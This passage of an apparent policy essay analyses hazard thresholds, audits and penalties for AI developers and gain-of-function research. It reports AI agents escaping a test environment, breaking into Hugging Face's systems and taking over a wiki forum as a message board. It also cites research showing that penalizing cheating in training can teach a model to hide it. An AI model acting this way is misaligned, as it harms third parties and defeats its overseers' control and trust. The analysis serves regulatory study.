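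Fixed thresholds also give developers a reason to stay just below them. A company that plans a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could cut it to 9.9 × 10²⁴ and avoid the presumption, with very little loss in the model's ability. Businesses do respond to thresholds this way. French firms take on several costly legal duties when they reach 50 employees, and Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen showed in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) that far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

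Outsiders would struggle to spot an AI developer deliberately keeping its training compute just under the threshold. Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, and outside estimates are too rough to distinguish a run just under the threshold from one just over it. The incentive to stay under is probably weak for the largest companies, whose models would have to be much less capable to fall below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. It is stronger for a company whose best model would fall near the threshold anyway.

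Lawmakers can make the threshold harder to evade by counting more of the compute that goes into a model. The recitals of the AI Act include compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data, and California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold helps more, but officials have to notice the model and judge it, which a simple trigger was supposed to make unnecessary.

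### Benchmark scores

A regulator could instead presume that a model is hazardous once it reaches a certain score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. A benchmark measures what a model can do, so efficiency gains would not weaken the threshold. The AI Act already lets the Commission supplement the compute threshold with benchmarks and use test results as one ground for designating a model.

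A test score is harder to use as a trigger than a count of operations because it depends on how the tester runs the test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes cybersecurity tests in which the model gets between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and is credited with solving it if at least one attempt succeeds. A model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would have an 18% chance of getting credit after 10 attempts and a 98% chance after 200. A developer that wanted a low score could stop early. A legal trigger would therefore have to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the time allowed, and someone other than the developer would have to run the test or watch it.

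Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of Google's 12 hardest challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. A threshold that separated dangerous models from harmless ones one year could cover nearly every new model the next. Google anticipated this and commissioned a harder set. A regulator would have to do the same every year or so, and each new version would reopen the argument about where to set the threshold.

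A score is better suited to starting an investigation than to deciding a hazard label. Google, for example, sets "alert thresholds" below the level of real concern and gives any model that reaches one a closer assessment.

### Lists of pathogens

Biologists have relied on lists for much longer. The published risk groups give an investigator a starting point she didn't choose. The federal list of select agents, which names the germs and toxins the government considers a severe threat to health or agriculture, has more force because a laboratory must register before possessing one and its staff must pass security checks.

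The select agent rules contain a presumption much like the EU's. Every strain of a listed agent is regulated by default, and whether a laboratory has a listed agent is a question of fact. The laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded, but it must supply the scientific evidence that the strain is harmless.

Until July 2026 the government also used lists to decide which experiments needed special review because others might misuse the results.

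| Policy | Agents covered | What the experiment must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15 named agents and toxins | Produce one of seven kinds of result, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment |
| 2024 | All select agents, risk group 4 and many agents in risk group 3; separately, any pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Produce one of nine kinds of result; for potential pandemic pathogens, make them more dangerous |
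| July 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | Produce one of seven kinds of result, and be capable of serious harm to society |

The lists still required some judgment, because a scientist who worked with a listed agent had to predict whether her experiment would make it spread more easily. But only a small number of laboratories had to make that judgment, and reviewers knew which ones. The seven results in the 2026 policy are almost the same as those of 2014, and the large change is that the government stopped limiting the question to named agents.

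### The switch to a test of consequences

The United States Government policy describes this as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach" but does not argue for it at length. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, likewise contrasts a limited list of regulated pathogens with a test based on what the research could lead to.

The case for the change is fairly strong, because lists go out of date. None of the 15 agents in the 2014 policy was a coronavirus, so the policy did not cover experiments to make a coronavirus spread more easily. A federal funding pause and later a separate review policy did cover some of that work. The government added laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to the select agent list only in November 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic. A list of known pathogens also omits anything that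 nobody has made yet. The 2026 policy explicitly covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural cells. Immune systems might fail to recognize these organisms.

The drawback is that researchers at every federally funded institution must now sort their own work into three categories whose boundaries are a matter of degree. Research that has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven results, and could do serious harm to society, counts as dangerous gain-of-function research and can't receive federal money. Research that "could potentially" produce one, with the same possible harm, can receive money only after an independent panel has reviewed it. Other research is unaffected, unless it falls under the policy's separate rules on foreign work. Under the policy, an outcome has "the potential" to occur if experts would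 see a "non-trivial likelihood" of it, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely.

"Serious harm" is just as open to interpretation. The policy's examples include trade losses in an important farm commodity and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. A footnote adds that the benefit of research that would contribute to medical countermeasures should be weighed against the harm. The scientist who proposed the project, and who presumably believes in its benefits, is the first to weigh them.

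In terms of the labeling inequality, the government raised H and also made the label vaguer. A scientist who decides that her work is dangerous gain-of-function research loses the federal grant, and one who decides that it might be faces a review meant to take up to 90 days. At NIH, which had not yet set its own rules for applying the policy, such work was still on hold in September 2026, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page. The government relies on audits and sanctions to counter the temptation to avoid the label.

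It could have kept a list as well. A rule could presume that any experiment meant to produce one of the seven results in a listed agent needs outside review, and apply the test of consequences to everything else. Reviewers could then easily check for the most familiar hazards without ignoring new ones. The select agent rules remain in force, so a list is already available.

NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 is closer to this combination. The present guidelines apply to work with engineered genetic material, so a laboratory that grows an unmodified natural pathogen can fall outside them. The draft would cover toxins, prions, natural agents that cause human disease, and genetically modified organisms other than plants. It would apply to all such biomedical research at any institution that receives NIH money, whoever funds the project.

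After widening the scope, NIH uses lists to decide how much review each project gets. According to NIH's table of changes (2026), one member of the biosafety committee could approve work with unmodified agents from risk group 2, or with toxins that are not on the select agent list. At present the whole committee must approve any project that needs its approval. A laboratory would need NIH's permission the first time it wanted to lower containment for an agent in risk group 3 or 4, while the local committee could decide for risk group 2. NIH would thus give a second opinion from outside the institution on the most dangerous listed agents, for the decision that a laboratory has most incentive to get wrong.

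ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety specialists, supports the move to a risk-based system but wants NIH to keep risk groups, which laboratories around the world understand and use as one part of a risk assessment. NIH plans to move the risk group lists out of the policy and into supporting material. That could make them easier to update, which would partly address the complaint that lists become outdated. NIH accepted comments on the draft until October 19, 2026.

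### Google's cybersecurity threshold

A fixed threshold is much less useful if the developer can change it. AI developers set most capability thresholds themselves, and Google reworded several of its own in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares the February version of Google's framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) with *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (Google DeepMind, 2025).

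| Hazard | Threshold in February 2025 | Threshold in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Significant help with high-impact attacks, cutting their overall cost at least tenfold | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Significant help to an actor with few resources, making a mass-casualty event substantially easier to cause | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
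| Faster AI research | AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |

Google removed both numbers, the tenfold saving and the doubling. It also dropped a second cybersecurity threshold, for cheap attacks on poorly defended organizations.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 older challenges, which put it above the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Those challenges test single tasks, such as exploiting a known software flaw. The model solved none of the 13 harder challenges, which simulate complete attacks. Google's experts concluded that it had not reached the critical threshold. Watchorn and Frederiksen, board members of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, object that the model may have reached that threshold as Google had worded it in February. They argue that outsiders can't tell whether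 a company has made a model safer or merely reclassified it.

Gemini 3 Pro may have crossed the old threshold, but Google's documents do not settle whether it did. The alert threshold is only a warning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached it without, in Google's judgment, reaching the critical level. The old threshold was based on how much a model would reduce an attacker's costs. The tests were still meant to show this, but the report gives no estimate of the reduction. The 13 failures do not rule out a tenfold reduction either, because a model could do most of the expensive steps and leave the rest to a human.

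Google had respectable reasons for the change. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest measures. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, the new method assesses the harm a model would do in the world, whereas the old one mainly assessed the model's abilities in isolation. Google had already acknowledged in the February framework that it was unclear how far its thresholds would correspond to real harm. A cheaper attack matters mainly if it leads to more or worse attacks, so a threshold based on harm is closer to what the public cares about. Google also kept its cybersecurity safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro, and its count of 11 successes included two in which the model had found shortcuts.

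But harm is much harder for an outsider to check than cost, and the biology results show how much the wording can matter. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical one. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on a test of troubleshooting in virology. Yet it did not reach the alert threshold under the new framework, which Google describes as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google again kept the safeguards as a precaution. Even so, a newer model with similar or better scores was rated lower on a new scale that Google had chosen and benefited from.

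Google revised the framework again in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.1 recommends stronger security and adds an earlier warning level for weapons but not for cyberattacks, for which it keeps the September wording. In a 2026 review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI welcomes the changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders.

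Companies could write the thresholds together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus on cybersecurity thresholds among the Forum's member AI companies. A shared threshold would be harder for one company to change just before a launch, but all the members would gain from a lenient one.

It is better for a public body to write the thresholds, with developers advising it. Companies can lobby the European Commission about the 10²⁵ figure, but none of them can rewrite it two months before releasing a model. The drawback is that officials may keep a number long after it has stopped fitting the technology. Companies that still write their own thresholds could at least assess the next model under both the old and new wording and publish both results. Google had already run the tests on Gemini 3 Pro, so this would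 have taken little extra work, and readers could have seen whether the new wording changed the label.

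## Penalties for classifying too low, and the audits they need

Even when a public body sets the threshold, the developer usually decides whether a model or experiment is above or below it. A government can encourage developers to decide honestly by penalizing false classifications.

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). People considering breaking a rule compare what they would gain with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Doubling a fine therefore deters roughly as well as doubling the chance of being caught. It also costs the government much less, because it can raise a fine by amending the statute, without hiring more inspectors. Taken to its limit, Becker's argument favors rare inspections and enormous fines.

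The labeling inequality, H > q(F + R), applies the same comparison to hazard labels. The invented AI developer would save $100 million by using the wrong low label. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the penalty F and the other losses R must together exceed $2 billion to outweigh that saving. If the chance is 25%, they must exceed only $400 million. The developer's other losses are $50 million, so the penalty alone must exceed $1.95 billion in the first case and $350 million in the second.

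Fines that large have practical problems. A young company may not have $2 billion, and it can't lose more than it owns. Officials may balk at a fine that looks out of proportion to one wrong form, and developers who expect this will take the threat less seriously. Auditors also make mistakes, and a larger fine gives a developer with a harmless model more to fear from an auditor who wrongly judges it dangerous. Some developers would give up useful work to avoid that risk.

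More frequent audits allow smaller fines, and there is good evidence that audits change what people report. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) describes an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority audited a random half of them, and the next year it sent some people in both halves a letter warning of either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more income, and the warning of a certain audit had the larger effect. Nearly all the cheating was in income that people reported themselves, and they hardly ever misreported wages, which their employers had already reported. Hazard labels resemble self-reported income, because the authorities usually have only the developer's word.

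Modest fines can work too if violations are easy to see. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). One additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. However, those mills had to measure and report their discharges regularly, and there is no comparable way to measure the danger of a virus or an AI model.

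### The US policy of July 2026

The US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research relies on written statements, audits and severe penalties more heavily than any AI law does. The investigator first attests in writing whether her work is or may be dangerous gain-of-function research. A signed statement that it neither is nor may be is called a negative attestation. An official appointed by her university then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the university attests that her answer is correct.

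The funding agency reviews the attestations on all proposals it is considering and looks for hazardous work the applicants missed. A single government-wide review body may also audit a random sample of "up to 25%" of the negative attestations each year. Its members must have no conflicts of interest.

A signed statement makes enforcement easier even if nobody audits it. A scientist who has signed can't later say she never considered the hazard, and investigators can compare her answer with her notebooks and emails. Because the university also signs, it has a reason to check her answer before the government does.

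The audits are the weaker part of the design. The 25% figure is a maximum, and the rule says only that the review body "may" audit, so it could audit nothing and still comply. NIH alone receives tens of thousands of grant applications a year, so even a much smaller share could mean a great many audits. The same body must also review the riskiest proposals, so its members will be tempted to neglect the audits.

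A list of dangerous agents would let auditors check more of the high-risk attestations with fewer reviews. Suppose researchers file 10,000 negative attestations in a year, and 500 of them concern agents on the select agent list. A random audit of 25% would take 2,500 reviews and miss about 375 of those 500. Checking all 500 and a random 5% of the rest would take 975 reviews. The policy provides for random audits by the review body, but the funding agencies already have to review the attestations and could do the targeted checks.

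### Funding bans and the False Claims Act

An investigator or institution that violates the United States Government policy may lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as her university's. These penalties cover the "deliberate issuance of false negative attestation" and some failures that are not deliberate. If a virus unexpectedly becomes more dangerous during an experiment, the scientist must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report such a result can lead to the same ban.

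The policy also makes it easier to bring lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. The falsehood must be "material", meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. Every recipient of a life-science grant will therefore have to agree in advance that compliance with the policy is material to payment.

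That clause helps the government because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant, though not decisive. Judges also consider whether officials refuse to pay when they learn of violations. If agencies routinely overlook false attestations, the clause will gradually lose its force.

In 2019, Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle one such suit, first brought by an employee, which alleged that the university had used falsified research data to obtain federal grants. That is far more than any fine in the new American AI laws.

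The government has already used a five-year ban in pathogen research. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services barred EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed federal money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and its former president, Peter Daszak. The department complained, among other things, that EcoHealth had filed a progress report nearly two years late and had not promptly reported an experiment in which a modified coronavirus may have grown faster than the grant allowed. EcoHealth disputed the findings. The case makes the threat of a ban more credible, but it is weak evidence of how well routine oversight detects violations. Members of Congress, journalists and federal officials had scrutinized EcoHealth for years because of its possible connection to the origin of a pandemic, and few laboratories will attract such attention.

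The ban does not affect a company that neither has nor wants federal money. Universities with federal funding must report their privately funded gain-of-function research once a year, but the policy only encourages institutions without such funding to adopt similar oversight. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop such research everywhere.

### What a ban costs a university and a scientist

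A hypothetical virologist has applied for a $2 million grant at a university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science funds. If she admits that the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, she loses the grant, so H is $2 million. If the review body audits the full 25% of negative attestations and recognizes half of the wrong ones it audits, the chance of being caught, q, is 12.5%.

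| Who loses the funds | Loss over five years | Expected loss at q = 12.5% | Gain from the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole university | $1 billion | $125 million | $2 million |
| The virologist alone, with $1 million a year in other federal funds | $5 million | $625,000 | $2 million |

The expected loss from a ban on the whole university is more than 60 times the $2 million gain. If the review body audited only 1% of the attestations, the expected loss would still be $5 million. A ban on the virologist alone doesn't outweigh the gain. Even if auditors recognized every wrong label they examined, they would have to audit more than 40% of the attestations, well above the ceiling, before her expected loss exceeded the gain.

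Five years without federal funds would end many academic careers, and the virologist may care much more about losing hers than about losing $5 million in grants. But she would be choosing between a certain loss now and an unlikely one later, and people often choose badly in that position.

The figure for the university is also misleading, because an agency would hesitate to close hundreds of innocent laboratories over one false form. If the university expected a complete ban in only 1 in 100 proven cases, its expected loss would fall to $1.25 million, less than the grant. A smaller penalty could deter better if the agency always imposed it. For example, a $50 million fine on the university would have an expected cost of $6.25 million.

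Penalties on the university are still the more promising of the two. A university has many grants at risk and can build a committee to check its scientists, who may each face the classification choice only once. The policy requires such a committee, with at least five qualified members, at institutions that propose or support potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. But a university that fears penalties may give the high label to any doubtful project and delay harmless work on vaccines.

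### Missing guidance

Scientists need to know what they are attesting to, but the policy's categories are hard to apply. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a digest of news coverage, even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the policy's vague wording could make the rules less clear. Vagueness makes penalties less fair and also weakens deterrence, because if reasonable experts disagree about whether a result is likely, a scientist can defend almost any answer and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that she lied.

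The agencies were supposed to clear up some of this in guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice published in July, said the agency would issue its guidance within 120 days of the policy, by November 17. A week after that date, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, showed none and advised institutions to keep watching for it. *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, a briefing from the law firm Butler Snow, had advised universities not to wait and to start by setting up the review committee, appointing the responsible official and preparing annual training.

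The delay gives scientists more reason to classify their work too low. Projects that NIH has flagged as possible gain-of-function research stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place, so a scientist who chooses the high label now faces a wait of unknown length. The agencies have until January 16, 2027 to put the new penalty terms into their grants and contracts, so scientists have this incentive before much of the enforcement system is in place.

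### Fines in AI law

Under AI laws, developers face fines rather than funding bans. The table lists the maximum penalties for the conduct most relevant to hazard labels.

| Law | Conduct punished | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | A large developer's materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or failure to follow its own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
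| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar failures, including false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Intentional or negligent breach of the developer's duties, or misleading information given to the Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 80 | Classifying a high-risk AI system as not high-risk in order to avoid the rules | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher; the lower of the two for small companies |

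The American fines are tiny compared with what the labeling inequality requires. For the invented developer, a single $1 million fine adds $50,000 to the expected cost of a wrong label if the chance of being caught is 5%, and $250,000 if it is 25%, while the gain is $100 million. A court might find several violations, but it would have to find more than 350 to deter the developer at a 25% chance of being caught. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which were still too low, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing the bill.

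The EU's percentage-based maximum fine is a better design because it grows with the company, as the gain from a wrong label usually does. If the invented developer had annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. That would deter it if its chance of being caught were 25%, but not if it were 5%.

A wrong label alone doesn't violate California's Senate Bill 53. The state's attorney general, who alone can seek fines, would have to show that the developer made a false or misleading statement or broke its own framework. The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. This protects honest mistakes, but also most optimistic readings of ambiguous tests, which are probably the most common reason for a low label.

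Punishing a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating Senate Bill 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were required only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. That ambiguity helped OpenAI defend itself, which gives developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks unless the law specifies what they must promise.

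Article 80 of the EU's AI Act is the closest thing in AI law to a penalty for under-classification, although it concerns ordinary software rather than frontier models. The Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk by default, such as screening job applicants, but a provider may decide that its system is exempt, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. If national authorities suspect the provider is wrong, they can evaluate the system and order changes. They can fine the provider for the misclassification itself if they establish that it chose the label "in order to circumvent" the rules. A provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine by correcting it in time.

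Providers have to document each exemption they claim and register the system in an EU database, which gives inspectors a list of low classifications to check. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in November 2025 to save companies paperwork, but Parliament and the member states kept it in the amendments agreed in 2026. The same amendments postponed the main duties for these systems from August 2026 to December 2027. Nobody yet knows how often inspectors will use the list or whether they can prove a provider's motive.

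### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big American enforcement case against a frontier developer relies on older laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew to be dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards, and broke its internal policies.

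According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. Hochberg (2026) reports in *Fixed or just hidden?* that OpenAI attributed the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events."

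The case concerns incidents and safety claims, not whether OpenAI put a model in the wrong hazard category, but it shows how a regulator might catch a false label. The complaint cites OpenAI's statement that it learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face, the victim, started the process that exposed the problem, not an inspector. Many of the other incidents may not have been reportable under Senate Bill 53, which generally requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

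California brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The maximum fine under the unfair competition law is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of pelvic mesh implants. Penalties under an old consumer law can thus be hundreds of times larger than the maximum for one violation of the state's new AI law. The state has also asked for an injunction, which could cost OpenAI more than any fine if it restricts how the company tests its models.

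That kind of liability depends partly on what the company told the public, so a prosecutor will find fewer false statements from a developer that makes no safety claims. Because the easiest way to avoid a misleading statement is to say nothing specific, disclosure laws need to specify what developers must say.

### When a penalty rewards not knowing

A law that punishes people for hiding what they know may encourage them not to find out. Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). If companies must pay for any harm they cause, even when they were careful, they have good reason to investigate risks, since ignorance doesn't reduce what they owe. If they pay only when they were careless, their incentive to investigate depends on how courts define carelessness. It remains if courts ask whether the company should have investigated,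 but can disappear if courts consider only what the company actually knew.

The invented AI developer illustrates the danger. Suppose again that its staff think there is a 30% chance the model has crossed the threshold, and that a $1 million test would show whether it has. The chance of being caught is 5% and the other figures are as before, but the law now fines only developers that knew their label was wrong. The table gives the expected cost of each choice under a small fine and a huge one.

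| The developer's choice | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and label it honestly | $31 million | $31 million |
| Test it and choose the low label whatever the result | $1.8 million | $152 million |
| Skip the test and choose the low label | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |

The huge fine makes lying the most expensive choice, as Becker would predict. But it doesn't change the cost of skipping the test, which was already the cheapest choice. A developer that would have lied can skip the test and honestly say it doesn't know how hazardous its model is, so the public learns no more about the model than before.

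Forcing companies to disclose what they find can have a similar effect. *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell, compares companies that must publish what they learn about their products' risks with companies that may keep it to themselves. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once the information exists. But companies may do more research if they can withhold unfavorable results, and voluntary disclosure sometimes leaves the public better off. Polinsky and Shavell find no such trade-off when companies are liable for all the harm they cause.

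American chemical regulation was long vulnerable to this problem. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but it didn't generally require them to look for any. EPA could order tests only after making certain findings about the chemical's risk or the extent of exposure to it, which was hard without test results. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office reported that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals in commerce when it began its reviews in 1979. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the courts made the problem worse, since people harmed by an untested product could rarely prove what had injured them.

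DuPont had researched the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, and EPA accused it of withholding evidence, including a 1981 finding that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. The settlement included a $10.25 million fine, which EPA called its largest ever of the kind. The journalist Nathaniel Rich later calculated that the settlement was less than 2% of DuPont's profits on PFOA that year. The penalty was too small to deter a company that knew about the risk, and a competitor that had never tested its workers would have had nothing to report.

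Some laws are written to cover people who avoid learning the truth. The False Claims Act treats "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of the truth as knowledge. The gain-of-function policy goes further by punishing scientists who fail to recognize an unexpected hazard, and the EU can fine AI developers for negligence. These rules would probably deter a scientist who suspects her virus has changed from canceling the test that would confirm it. They work less well when nobody clearly suspected a hazard, because a prosecutor must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have checked.

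### A duty to test

Lawmakers can deal with the problem more directly by requiring the test and punishing developers that skip it. Officials can easily see that a required report is missing, but they may never discover a wrong label. If the hypothetical developer had a 90% chance of being caught skipping the test, a fine of about $34 million would make skipping it more expensive than testing and labeling honestly. The law would still need a heavy penalty for developers that test and then lie, but developers could no longer escape punishment by staying ignorant.

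The remaining way for a developer to avoid a high classification is to run a bad test. Suppose a careless $1 million test satisfies the duty but detects a dangerous model only 20% of the time. If the developer honestly follows its result, the expected cost is about $7.6 million, compared with $31 million for a test that always finds the danger. The developer saves more than $23 million without lying. A duty to test therefore has to specify the test conditions, as a benchmark trigger would.

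Drug regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the largest American testing companies, had fabricated results that manufacturers used to show that drugs and pesticides were safe. A court later convicted three of the company's former officials of fraud. The FDA responded in 1978 with rules on good laboratory practice, which require laboratories to write the plan for a safety study in advance, keep the raw data and have a separate unit check the work. The FDA can inspect the records and disqualify a laboratory that breaks the rules, so it can punish a missing notebook or an unexplained change of plan without proving that the final judgment was dishonest.

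The same approach would suit AI tests. A regulator could require developers to write down in advance which results would put a model over the threshold, and to keep the logs of every run. It could then fine a developer for deleting a log or omitting a run, which is much easier to prove than that a senior scientist didn't believe her own reading of the evidence. In pathogen research, a duty to test must not include experiments that would create the hazard. Regulators can still require scientists to record their predictions, run the safer tests first and stop when a result exceeds a limit set in advance.

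Hochberg's work mainly uses a mathematical model to show that penalizing an AI system for cheating during training can teach it to hide the cheating. It doesn't extend the model to companies, whose managers can already read a statute and plan around it. Hochberg also points out that rigorous testing can delay launches and reduce revenue, while companies hold nearly all the relevant data and decide what to disclose. When the press revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum and used it as a message board, the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. Hochberg wants developers to report incidents and their fixes to an independent body, but doubts that any organization today has enough access and authority to collect such reports from the whole industry. Without that access, a regulator can fine a developer for a missing report but will struggle to tell whether the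 reports it receives are complete.

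## Safe harbors and a lower price for the cautious label

A regulator that struggles to catch wrong labels could instead reduce H, the extra cost of the high label in the labeling inequality, H > q(F + R). Supporters of this approach think many developers misclassify their work because they would lose a product launch or a grant if they labeled it honestly. A bigger fine doesn't reduce that loss. Anthropic's experience fits this view, since the company accepted a high label whose safeguards it could manage, while Karnofsky felt strong pressure to avoid the next label up, which implied a pause.

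Coal mining is a cruder example. A 1969 federal law required American mine operators to sample the dust their miners breathed, which causes lung disease, and send the samples to a government laboratory. An operator whose sample exceeded the limit received a citation and a fine. *Equal Treatment for Regulatory Science* (Wagner and Michaels, 2004) reports that miners compared this to asking drivers to tell the police whenever they speed. In the 1990s the laboratory discovered that operators had tampered with hundreds of samples. The suspicious samples came from about a third of the mines the law covered, and courts eventually convicted more than 200 operators and their contractors.

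Only part of H should fall, because some of it pays for safeguards, which are the purpose of the label. The rest comes from sources such as lawsuits, paperwork and lost customers, and may do little for safety. Suppose safeguards account for $30 million of the hypothetical AI developer's $100 million. If the developer had only a 5% chance of being caught, removing the other $70 million wouldn't make it honest, because the wrong label would have an expected cost of $2.55 million, still far less than $30 million. If the chance were 25%, removing the $70 million would reduce the penalty needed to deter the wrong label from $350 million to $70 million. A lower H therefore works best alongside audits and penalties, which can then be more moderate.

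Governments and companies can reduce the disadvantages of honest classification by protecting developers that adopt the high label as a precaution, reducing penalties for those that report their own mistakes, or ending the automatic consequences of a hazard finding.

### Protecting a precautionary label

A developer that can't rule out a hazard can adopt the high label without conceding that the hazard exists, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. A developer's lawyers might still advise using the low label, because with the high one, victims of later misuse could tell a jury that the company had rated its own product dangerous and sold it anyway.

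American courts have dealt with a similar problem over repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person generally can't use repairs made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, partly because owners might otherwise leave the hazard in place. The rule doesn't cover precautions taken before anyone is hurt, so hazard labels would need their own rule. Legislators could bar plaintiffs from using a precautionary label to prove that the developer knew its model was dangerous, but let them sue if the developer failed to install the safeguards the label required.

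The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates why developers should remain liable for the safeguards. The coding model was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The company said it was taking a precautionary approach and had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the safeguards that the Midas Project said were missing as protection against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities.

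OpenAI argued that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It had put this interpretation in the model's safety report, and it said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed with OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous.

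OpenAI had thus accepted a burdensome label for one ability but avoided part of the burden by giving a low rating to another ability, which it could measure only roughly. Nolan reports that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state's later suit against OpenAI concerns other conduct.

The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI could discourage companies from rating their models honestly. If OpenAI had rated the model below High, its framework would not have required the safeguards, and the group would have had no such complaint. The group could use public documents to compare the rating with the framework, but outsiders could rarely prove that a low rating was misleading and made in bad faith. Suppose a company is certain to be caught if it accepts a high label and omits the safeguards, but has a 5% chance of being caught if it falsely chooses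 a low label. If the fine is $1 million for either violation, the expected fine is 20 times larger for the company that chose the honest label.

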